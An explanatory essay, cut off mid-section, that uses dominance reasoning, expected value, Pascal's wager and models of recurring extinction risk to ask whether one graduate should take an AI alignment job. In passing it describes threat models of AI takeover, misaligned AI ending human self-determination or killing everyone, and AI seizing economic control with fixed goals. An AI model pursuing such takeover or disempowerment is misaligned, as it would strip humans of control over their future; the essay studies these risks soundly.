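# Is it worth trying to solve AI alignment if it may be unsolvable, and how much can one person add?

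## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Many researchers fear that failure could lead to human extinction, and some of them doubt that anyone will succeed in time. Suppose a computer science graduate thinks there is a 5% chance that researchers will solve alignment in time, and an alignment research group offers her a job. Should she take it, or should she join a campaign to slow AI development or work on preventing pandemics instead?

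The 5% is a forecast about a whole field, but her decision also depends on what her own work would add and what she would leave undone elsewhere.

### What counts as solving alignment in time

Alignment concerns a system's motives. An aligned system may still lack the skill to do what its user wants, and it may faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer, as the AI news publication Transformer points out in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Solving alignment would not ensure that people use AI well.

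Researchers worry most about aligning systems that become more capable than the people supervising them. The AI company Anthropic explained the difficulty with a chess analogy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Developers cannot correct a system's bad behaviour if they cannot recognise it.

An existential catastrophe is either premature human extinction or the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential for a good future. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sets it out in *Existential Risk*. It specifies "premature" because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive without a say in what happens.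 Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the main methods for training chatbots, includes this possibility when he warns of an AI takeover in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but that it would end human self-determination even if nobody did.

Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is partly because nobody has yet had to align a system far more capable than humans. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that simple interventions have worked well on current models, and that humans need only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Having AI systems propose, run and assess the experiments is called automated alignment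 research. His colleague Evan Hubinger also thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the hard parts are still to come, because people can still read and check what today's models do. Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a famously hard problem in theoretical computer science. He thinks the evidence does not rule out alignment being as hard as Apollo.

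They also disagree about how long "in time" means. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he expects the matter to be decided in the next two to ten years and doubts that researchers will settle their basic disputes before then. Leike himself warns that if AI automates AI research, capabilities may improve so fast that little time remains.

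Some of the disagreement is about the word "solve". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values give no single fixed target and that no general method can guarantee aligned behaviour across open-ended conditions, though narrow and well-specified objectives are achievable. A reader who demands such a guarantee will put the chance of a solution near zero. The graduate uses "solve" in a weaker sense, to mean finding methods reliable enough that people can build and use systems more capable than themselves without an existential catastrophe.

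Her 5% also doesn't imply a 95% chance of catastrophe, because governments might halt development or AI progress might stall. Others have estimated the chance of catastrophe directly, which is a different question from hers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

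### Three cases

What matters for her choice is whether more work would change anything. There are three cases:

- Safe anyway: things go well without more work, for instance because existing methods turn out to suffice.
- Decided by effort: more work can change the outcome.
- Lost anyway: no feasible amount of work can prevent the catastrophe.

In 2023, Anthropic drew a similar division between optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It warned that the pessimistic scenarios might look just like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

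Researchers disagree about which case is true. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso tells Transformer that he left his AI safety job at the end of 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough, which fits the "safe anyway" case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds in an essay that people's choices can change the size of the risk, which fits the middle case. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and disputes that essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

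The third case needs more care because there are several kinds of work on AI risk. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so the only way left to stay safe is not to build one. Alignment research couldn't change the outcome in that scenario, but a campaign against building the system still could.

We can't tell from the graduate's forecast how she divides her belief among the cases. Suppose that catastrophe follows whenever alignment stays unsolved. One person might give 5% to safe anyway and 95% to lost anyway. Another might think that the present effort has a 5% chance of solving the problem, and that ten times that effort would very probably solve it. Both would forecast 5%, but only the second believes that further alignment work could change the outcome.

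### Terms for comparing options

One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. *Ranking*, a chapter of an open textbook on decision theory, gives the example of someone who enjoys camping and staying at home equally in dry weather but hates camping in the rain. For that person, staying at home weakly dominates camping. An option strictly dominates another if it is better in every case. A cheaper ticket for a flight strictly dominates a more expensive one for the same seat, whether or not the plane leaves on time.

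Dominance reasoning requires no probabilities, so it is useful to someone who does not trust her own 5% estimate, but it only works if her choice cannot influence which case occurs. *Ranking* takes an illustration from the philosopher Jim Joyce. A man in a rough neighbourhood offers to "protect" a driver's windshield for $10, and a new one costs $400. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, the driver is $10 better off for having refused, so refusing seems to dominate. But drivers who refuse tend to find the glass smashed. The graduate would make the same mistake if she divided the future into "researchers solve alignment" and "they do not" and concluded that she might as well take the pleasanter job either way, because research affects which of those futures comes about. Her choice does not affect whether more alignment work could change the outcome, so that division meets the requirement.

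The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a lottery for a holiday. If a trip to Cardiff is worth 1 to someone and a trip to Amsterdam 0, a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.75. According to the orthodox theory, a person should prefer the option with the highest expected value. This method can weigh a large gain in one case against a small loss in another, where dominance doesn't rank the options, but the chooser has to supply both the probabilities and the values.

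Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative one gives up by choosing an option. If someone skips a $100 shift to attend a free concert, the opportunity cost is $100. For the graduate, the opportunity cost of the alignment job includes whatever she would have achieved in the best other job she could take.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's effect is good or bad, as when someone waters a wilting plant without knowing if drought or root rot is killing it. It differs from doubt about whether the action will have any effect, because the action could do harm rather than just waste the person's time.

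### Humanity's effort and one person's

Twenty volunteers at a food bank pack 400 boxes in an evening. Their total contribution is 400 boxes and their average contribution is 20. A twenty-first volunteer arrives when the tables are nearly full, so the total rises only to 404. Her marginal contribution, the difference made by one more unit of effort given what everyone else does, is 4 boxes. If she had been the only person able to repair a broken conveyor belt, her marginal contribution could have been far above the average.

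The graduate needs the marginal figure, which is how much one more researcher would add. Dividing what alignment researchers have achieved by their number gives the average. The small size of the field (perhaps 600 people working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, by Transformer's estimate) does not show how far above or below that average one more researcher's contribution would be.

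People often confuse the question of whether humanity should put effort into alignment, which concerns total contribution, with the question of whether this particular graduate should, which concerns marginal contribution. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, addressed the first when he wrote, as quoted in Transformer, that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He was describing a world where people try very hard, with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, which one graduate cannot supply.

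Whether humanity should work on alignment therefore does not settle whether the graduate should. A country short of doctors should train more of them, but a gifted violinist should not necessarily enrol in medical school. The graduate has to ask how well she would do the work, what she would otherwise do, and whether someone equally good would take the job if she declined, which is the problem of replaceability. Conversely, even if humanity is already spending about the right amount on alignment, a person with a rare skill could still do more good there than anywhere else.

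The middle case, where effort decides the outcome, also covers fewer futures when the question is about one person. In some futures, doubling the whole field would turn failure into success, but adding a single researcher may not. One more researcher changes the outcome only where it is already close.

Career advice often moves from whether a problem is worth trying to solve to how much one person can add. The podcast host Rob Wiblin introduces Christiano's lectures by describing a grave risk that people can still reduce, then urges listeners who are able to find a full-time job working on it. Whether a particular listener should do so depends on an estimate of what they would add. Between these two questions is a third, which is what an organisation should work on. In *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* (2022), Harth leaves private individuals free to work on whatever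 they like and criticises the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential nonprofit that has long worked on alignment.

### The positions

Some people hold that trying cannot leave us worse off, since we have nothing to lose if humanity is doomed anyway. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* describes this reasoning but instead compares options by probability times value, as defenders of expected value do. Some philosophers answer that a person may ignore a small enough chance of making a difference. Others prefer different work. MIRI's researchers now look to governments to avert extinction, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Problem*, Irving wants a pause in AI development, and Großmann wants investment in making institutions more resilient. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would work for a global pause and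 keep alignment research ready as a backup. There is also a worry that alignment work does harm. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, for example, that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover, which the others take seriously, overblown and centralised control of AI the greater danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

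## The argument that trying cannot lose

People who think we have nothing to lose by working on alignment are relying on dominance. Suppose a hiker has not come home. He may have walked out safely by another path, he may be lying injured where searchers could reach him in time, or he may already be dead. A neighbour with nothing else to do that day doesn't know which is true, but she should search anyway, because searching may save him if he is injured and makes no difference otherwise.

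The three cases for alignment line up in the same way:

| | Safe anyway | Decided by effort | Lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on alignment | Good future | Higher chance of a good future | Catastrophe |
| Refrain | Good future | Lower chance of a good future | Catastrophe |

Working is as good as refraining in the outer columns and better in the middle one, so it weakly dominates refraining. Nobody has to estimate how likely each case is, or how much the work raises the chance of a good future in the middle column. Finnigan explains in *The Buddha’s Lucky Throw and Pascal’s Wager* that a standard rule of decision theory is to pick an act that dominates all the others, if there is one. Someone who shares Leike's optimism and someone who shares Hubinger's doubts would reach the same conclusion from the table.

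Someone who is certain that more work cannot change the outcome has no such reason to try. She gives the middle column a probability of zero, and the two acts tie in the other columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* makes the same point about a strict atheist, who gives God's existence a probability of zero and so has no reason to bet on it. Few pessimists about AI are that certain. According to Bensinger and colleagues, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%", rather than 100%, if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term.

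### Four conditions

The argument holds only if working on alignment requires no sacrifice and does no harm, if the only alternative is not working on it, and if the choice does not affect whether alignment can be solved.

The neighbour had nothing else to do that day, so she lost nothing by searching. If she had to miss a day's pay to search, she would be worse off whenever the hiker turned out to be safe or dead. She could also do harm, for instance by trampling the tracks that a trained searcher needs. The argument that trying cannot lose would also fail for alignment work if that work sped up the building of dangerous systems.

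She may also have more than two options. If she can search the north slope or the south slope, both are better than staying at home, but neither dominates the other, because the hiker could be on either. Denis Diderot made this kind of objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God when he remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* has a table with two rival gods, each of whom rewards his own worshippers and punishes the other's, so neither form of worship dominates. The graduate is in a similar position if she could either research alignment or campaign for a halt to AI development. Research helps if the problem is solvable in time, and the campaign helps if it isn't but governments are willing to act.

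The last condition rules out dividing the cases into success and failure, as the windshield example showed. The neighbour's three cases meet the condition, because whether a search could save the hiker was settled before the neighbour set out. The three cases for alignment also meet it.

### Adding a cost

Almost everyone who works on alignment gives something up to do it. For a graduate, that includes whatever good she would have done in another job, and perhaps some salary and some years in a city she likes.

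Let V be the value of a good future compared with a catastrophe, and let c be the cost of working, in the same units. In the middle case, let q be the chance of a good future if she refrains, and t the amount by which her work raises that chance. The table becomes:

| | Safe anyway | Decided by effort | Lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on alignment | V − c | (q + t)V − c | −c |
| Refrain | V | qV | 0 |

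Working is now worse in both outer columns, however small c is, so it no longer dominates. If tV is less than c, working is worse in the middle column too, and refraining strictly dominates. If tV is greater than c, neither act dominates, and she has to weigh the columns by their probabilities.

Let s be the probability of safe anyway and e the probability of decided by effort. A catastrophe counts as zero, so the third case contributes only the cost. The expected values are:

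- Work: sV + e(q + t)V − c
- Refrain: sV + eqV

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves etV − c. The graduate should therefore work on alignment if

**P(decided by effort) × her chance of tipping the outcome × the value at stake > the cost**

Her 5% forecast does not appear in this test because the terms for what would happen without her are the same on both lines and cancel. Of the two people described earlier who share that forecast, the one who sees no middle case has an e of zero and shouldn't give up anything to try. For the other, whether to try depends on t, V and c.

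To apply the test with numbers, suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance that the hiker is injured and within reach, and that, if he is, one more searcher adds one percentage point to the chance of finding him in time. Her search then has a 0.3% chance of saving his life, so she should go if she values his life at more than about 333 days' pay, which makes the decision easy. If thousands of people were already searching and she added only a thousandth of a percentage point, she would have to value his life at more than about 333,000 days' pay. The chance that he can be saved is 30% in both examples, and only the difference she makes to the search has changed.

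Dominance reasoning appealed to people who distrust estimates of how tractable alignment is. But if working on alignment means giving up something else, they have to estimate its tractability after all, as well as their own influence.

Defenders of the argument might try to restore dominance by finding a benefit that comes in every case. Finnigan describes an argument of this kind in the *Apaṇṇaka Sutta*, which records teachings from around 400 BCE. The Buddha advises householders to accept karma and rebirth because accepting them leads to good conduct. If there is no rebirth, they still win the praise of the wise, and if there is, they can expect a happy rebirth as well. A graduate who would enjoy alignment research more than any other job might similarly argue that she gains even if her research changes nothing. But she gives up the good she could have done for other people elsewhere, and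 her enjoyment does not compensate them.

### How Pascal moved from dominance to expectation

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, followed the same steps in his unfinished notes on whether to believe in God. In *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (1972), the philosopher Ian Hacking identified three arguments in those notes, one based on dominance and two on expectation.

In Pascal's dominance argument, if God exists, someone who bets on God gains everything and someone who bets against God gets misery. If God does not exist, both keep what they have. He concludes that "if you lose, you lose nothing".

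In this table, the worst result of betting on God is at least as good as the best result of betting against him, which philosophers call superdominance. Betting on God would therefore still be the better choice even if the bet influenced the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* considers the possibility that God helps people to bet on him, which would make God's existence more probable given that someone has done so. The alignment table lacks superdominance, because people who work on alignment may still end in catastrophe and people who refrain may enjoy a good future. The argument therefore fails if the choice affects which case is true.

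Pascal then imagines an opponent who worries that he may "wager too much". A believer might give up pleasures he would otherwise have enjoyed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a happy hedonist and a miserable puritan. If there is no God, the hedonist has the better life, so betting on God no longer dominates.

Pascal replies with an argument from expectation. He supposes the chances are even and the stake is one life. A prize of two lives would make the bet fair, since half of two is one, and a prize of three would make it foolish to refuse. The weak point is the even chance, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Not knowing whether something is true does not make it 50% likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but nobody thinks it has a one-in-two chance of winning. Likewise, the graduate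 cannot give "decided by effort" a third of her probability just because it is one of three cases. If she split "lost anyway" into two kinds of catastrophe, the same reasoning would reduce that to a quarter.

In his last step, Pascal makes the reward infinite. An infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is infinite, unless the probability is infinitely small, so the bet is worth any finite stake and the exact probability stops mattering. Making V enormous but finite doesn't have the same effect for alignment, because small enough values of e and t still bring the product below c. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Byl's remark that a large enough finite reward can also justify a bet on a very improbable God. How large the reward must be depends on the probability, so the graduate still needs rough figures for e and t.

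### What other people do

Game theorists use "dominant" in a related sense, for a strategy that is best for a player whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses, so confessing is a dominant strategy. The first table above does not show that alignment work is dominant in this sense, because its columns describe how hard the problem is and leave out what other people choose.

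Suppose the searchers find the hiker, and it takes four people to carry him down. A volunteer who gives up a day's pay to help makes the rescue possible only if exactly three others come. If two others come, there are still too few people to carry him, and if four come, they can manage without her. In both cases she loses a day's pay for nothing, so her best choice depends on how many others come.

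Alignment research is often like this. One more researcher may give a team enough people to test a safety method before a company relies on it, or she may produce a result that someone else would have published the same month. Her chance of tipping the outcome, t, therefore depends on her colleagues as well as her talent. If tV exceeds c when few people work on the problem but not when many do, neither working on it nor refraining is a dominant strategy.

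If she had no other use for her time, turning up would be a weakly dominant strategy, because she would lose nothing by being the fifth person at the stretcher. But her time does have other uses, so turning up is not dominant, just as trying was not dominant in the table. It helps the graduate that she can count the people already working on alignment far more easily than she can find out how hard the problem is.

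### Assuming that one's own plan will work

In conversation, the argument usually takes a more practical form. A researcher has a plan that works only if some unlikely assumption is true. She reasons that if the assumption is false, everyone is dead anyway, so she may as well assume it is true.

This argument is partly right. A search leader who has decided to go out should plan as if the missing hiker is alive, because no plan will help him if he is dead. She should pack blankets and start with the places where an injured man could survive the night. Similarly, in the test above, the cases where effort makes no difference didn't affect the result, except through the resources used.

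But she would be wrong to assume that he is in the one gully with a good path. He may be alive somewhere else, where nobody is looking while she searches the gully. Her assumption that he can still be saved covers every case in which a search could matter, but assuming he is in the gully leaves out the cases in which she would need to search elsewhere.

Making the assumption also means ignoring what is lost if it is false. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails, and explains that assuming the worst is a poor way to judge it. Assuming the best is no better, because someone who assumed heads would take the bet even if tails cost $5,000.

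Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, criticized "dead anyway" reasoning in 2022, although he thought humanity was almost certain to lose. His main objection was that people don't reason this way in the worlds where humanity survives. He expected the survivors to have faced how bad things were and kept improving their position, so that they could use a stroke of luck when it came. People who assume in advance that they will get a particular stroke of luck are less likely to be ready for a different one.

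Yudkowsky had given an example of such preparation in a September 2021 group chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He wanted somebody to build the ability to run sizeable machine learning projects in secret, with trustworthy staff. He had only "a few stupid ideas" to try with it himself, but he thought humanity would plausibly need it in any world where alignment turned out to be easier than he expected. This ability would be useful after many different surprises, unlike work on a single method, which helps only if that method works.

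Yudkowsky also objected that people rarely stop at one assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that:

- there are ten years left
- tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will reveal its goals
- the company will stop if those goals are dangerous
- the company's rivals will stop too
- the eventual fix will also work on more capable models

Each of these assumptions may seem tolerable on its own. But if each has a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is 9% for two assumptions and 0.24%, or about one in 400, for five. She may still think of the world she is planning for as a 30% bet. Yudkowsky thought that if staking everything on an improbable assumption ever made sense, a person could do it exactly once, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count.

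The combined chance is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together. If a single underlying fact made all five true or all five false, the chance would stay at 30%. The researcher has to estimate how likely each assumption is given the others, and she can't do that if she has stopped tracking them.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that in a field this new and unforgiving, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice. He supported this with comparisons to rocket prototypes and computer security but gave no data. People do tend to be too hopeful about their own plans, but knowing this isn't enough to work out how far to lower their estimates.

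Yudkowsky proposed that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, replied that this was a sound strategy with a depressing name, and suggested an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Limiting losses, though tempting, almost always fails for a player who is far behind. He should instead work out which cards could still win him the game (his "outs") and play so that he wins if one of them comes up.

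Ladish thinks people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment strategies, talented researchers or policies that buy time, rather than betting on one clever scheme. He also expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he considers it legitimate to work on just one of them, even if the others probably won't go right.

The test partly supports Ladish here. Suppose a plan has the same five requirements, each with a 30% chance, and a researcher raises one of them to 40%. The chance that the whole plan works rises from 0.24% to 0.32%. She has made a real difference, but her ten-point improvement to one requirement adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the plan's chance of success. Her work may still be worth the effort if enough is at stake, provided that she judges it by the smaller increase.

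The card game analogy is misleading in one respect, because a Magic player knows what is in his deck, while nobody has a full list of the ways AI development could go well. Ladish partly acknowledges this when he says that the real world is much more complex. Someone who plays to the only out he can think of may spoil others he hasn't noticed. For instance, if he exaggerates the evidence of danger to win a few months' delay, officials may not believe the next warning, which could be more important.

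The same temptation appears on a larger scale when people choose which view of alignment to work from. On the hard view, powerful AI agents will by default pursue goals we don't share and destroy what we value. On the easy view, some part of that is wrong. A researcher who leans towards the hard view may still decide to work as if the easy one were true, because she thinks we are doomed otherwise. She can check that decision by multiplying the probability of each view by the good she could do if it were true. Suppose she gives the hard view 80% and the easy view 20%, and could do three times as much good if alignment were easy. Working from the hard view would still have the higher expected value, by 0.8 to 0.6. If she could do five times as much good, working from the easy view would be better, by 1.0 to 0.8. She can ignore the hard view altogether only if she could do nothing useful if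 it were true.

If alignment is easy enough, AI companies will solve it without her help, and her work will make no more difference than if failure were certain.

The "dead anyway" argument justifies setting aside the cases in which nothing people do matters, once they have accounted for what they give up by trying. Yudkowsky is right that it justifies nothing more, and that people have to keep their honest probabilities for the other cases. A researcher who gives her method a 2% chance of working can still work on it full time and write her code as if the method will succeed. But she should say 2% when a funder asks, and use the same figure when deciding whether to join a colleague's project instead.

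## The argument from expected value

Someone who admits that alignment work has a cost can still defend it by pointing to what is at stake. Suppose a dam stands above a town of 50,000 people. An inspection has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a collapse that would drown everyone, while the same money spent at the local clinic would save five people for certain. The inspection will probably change nothing, but it saves 50 lives in expectation, so by that measure the town should pay for it.

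Many people defend alignment work by arguing that a small reduction in the probability of a very large loss can outweigh a sure, modest good. In the test etV > c, they expect V to be so large that the product exceeds the cost even if e and t are small.

### Counting everyone who might live

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimates how many people could live if humanity survives. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10 million billion lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives. Space settlement or conscious software would make the number far larger. Bostrom therefore proposes that, as a rule of thumb, anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability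 of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). As the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill describe it in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), he argued that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance of humanity eventually settling space. They defend a broader view, strong longtermism, according to which the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

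Greaves and MacAskill respond to the objection that the effects of most actions become impossible to predict after a few decades. They argue that some conditions last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and rule by a superintelligent AI could be another. If people can change the chance that the world enters such a condition, the expected effect of their actions does not fade.

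They then compare several ways to spend $100. Insecticide-treated bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The benefit of work on extinction and AI risks depends on how many people they expect to live in the future. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion. Their most cautious one, 100 trillion, leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 100 trillion are to come | Lives saved if a trillion trillion are to come |
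|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 trillion |

On the cautious estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but its figure also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers know roughly how much of the sky they have searched and how often large asteroids hit Earth. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On these figures, $1 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 reduces it by one in a trillion. The 0.1% is cautious compared with the median answer of 5% in surveys of AI researchers, but no survey supports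 the 1%.

### Counting only people alive today

Most of the people counted in these sums will never exist if humanity dies out. Many readers will doubt that failing to bring someone into existence is a loss comparable to a death, but they can leave future people out and still get a large number.

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the absolute probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, preventing one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and preventing 10 saves 80,000. Saving that many people with bednets would cost about $320 million. One career may not be able to prevent 10 microdooms. Even if it can, the chance that it averts a catastrophe is only one in 100,000, and some philosophers would ignore a chance that small.

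The figure of 80,000 is somewhat generous. As Christiano notes, people might survive an AI takeover, and then they would lose their say in the future rather than their lives. Malaria also kills mostly young children, who lose more years of life than the average person would in a catastrophe.

Governments make similar calculations when they decide how much to spend on road safety. Suppose a country of 100 million people is willing to pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. A programme that cuts every citizen's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in 100,000 prevents 1,000 expected deaths, so it is worth up to $5 billion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to longtermism.

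The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a society should accept in exchange for the wealth that AI could bring. They imagine a planner who acts for everyone and must decide whether to build an AI that would take over economic decisions. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the AI and by 30% a year with an aligned one, but if the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once. Let W₀ be total welfare without the AI and W₁ total welfare with an aligned one. The planner should build the AI only if the probability of misalignment is below 1 − W₀/W₁.

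In their baseline, that limit is only 0.28%, because they assume that each increase in consumption adds less to welfare than the one before, and that welfare approaches a ceiling. For people near the ceiling, becoming richer adds too little welfare to justify much risk of dying. The strength of this effect depends on a measure of risk aversion, which Growiec and Prettner set at 1.5. At 1, the ceiling disappears and the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%.

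The limit also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. The published results imply that the model sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With consumption at 100 times subsistence and everything else in the baseline unchanged, the same equations give a limit of about 6%. The 0.28% limit therefore depends on the chosen settings, although most of the researchers Growiec and Prettner list give estimates of AI risk above 6% too.

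Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with risk aversion at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that society spends far too little on alignment research. But their planner is buying complete safety, and the model doesn't specify how much risk a given amount of research would remove. Their result shows that successful research would be worth an enormous amount. Someone who doubts that alignment is solvable can agree with that and still not want to fund the research.

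### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermists overstate the value of reducing existential risk. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* starts from Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. Thorstad objects to how such calculations treat later risks, background risk and the size of the future population.

Bostrom's figure includes people who would live hundreds of millions of years from now. Preventing a catastrophe this century lets those people live only if humanity also survives every century in between. A model that Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward* shows how much this matters. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If r is 20%, the chance of surviving this century is 80%, the chance of surviving the next one too is 64%, and so on. Adding up all these chances gives the expected number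 of centuries that humanity will survive:

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4

In general the sum is (1 − r)/r, which is close to 1/r when r is small. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries. Bostrom's billion years is 10 million centuries, so an expected future that long would need a risk of about one in 10 million per century.

Now suppose people halve the risk for this century alone, from 20% to 10%. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect five centuries in all, counting this one. A ten-point increase in the chance of getting through is therefore worth half a century of human life. Halving a risk of 2% gives the same answer, because the increase is one point but the expected future is 50 centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century, whatever the risk was.

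If the danger is permanent, a pessimist should value each microdoom less, because whatever she saves is likely to be lost soon afterwards. One microdoom is worth 200 times as much at a risk of 0.1% per century as at 20%. This is surprising because people usually assume that making the world safer matters more when the world is more dangerous.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might help the pessimist. In one, the value of each century rises in proportion to time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50 centuries like ours if the risk is 0.2% per century, but still only half a century if it is 20%. In another, people can cut the risk by a tenth in every future century at once. Starting from 20%, they would gain five-ninths of a century.

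Background risk is the risk from everything other than the threat someone is working on. If pandemics and wars had a 50% chance of ending humanity this century, preventing an AI catastrophe would save later generations only half the time. Greaves and MacAskill base their larger estimates of future population on how many people a planet or a galaxy could support. But people may choose not to fill the space available, and richer societies have tended to have fewer children.

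### If the danger is temporary

Longtermists can reply that the risk is high now but will fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technologies have given humanity the means to destroy itself, but if people learn to manage them, they will reach a period of relative safety.

The table below applies his model to several possible futures. It assumes a population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years, or about 14 billion lives per century.

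| Risk of extinction per century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one, counting this one | Lives saved by preventing one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 5 | 69,000 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 19 | 270,000 |
| 20% for 5 centuries, then 0.1% | 413 | 5.7 million |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 million |

If the danger ends with this century, preventing a microdoom is worth 200 times as much as it would be if the danger were permanent. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, most of that extra value disappears. The longtermist argument therefore depends on the risk falling soon and by a large amount.

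Growth economists have suggested one reason why it might. In models by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, which Growiec and Prettner describe, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people become richer they spend more on staying alive, and the risk eventually declines unless something, such as a failure to coordinate, prevents them from acting. AI could raise or lower the risk. An aligned system might design vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament, but AI might also help people make pathogens. Growiec and Prettner add that if an AI took control with fixed goals that ignored the growing danger, nobody would invest enough in safety.

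Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported. His doubts reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe, but only near-certainty that the hypothesis is false would reduce it to the value in a permanently dangerous world. Suppose the graduate gives the last row of the table a 10% chance and the first row 90%. She should then expect about 105 centuries if humanity survives this one, which is 21 times the figure for permanent danger. Nearly all of that value depends on the 10% chance, which is not a tiny probability.

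### Malaria nets or AI safety

Alignment work can be worth choosing even if it isn't astronomically valuable. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) compares giving $10,000 to a malaria charity with giving it to AI safety, and calculates how long humanity's future must be for the AI safety gift to do more good.

At $4,000 a life, a $10,000 donation to the malaria charity saves 2.5 people. For AI safety, Kosonen uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions that the risk this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. A $10,000 donation is one 100,000th of the $1 billion, so it cuts the risk by one in 10 billion. To match 2.5 lives, that cut must protect 25 billion people. Kosonen counts only people who live after the next 100 years. With 11 billion people alive at a time and lifespans of 80 years, it would take about 182 years to reach 25 billion lives.

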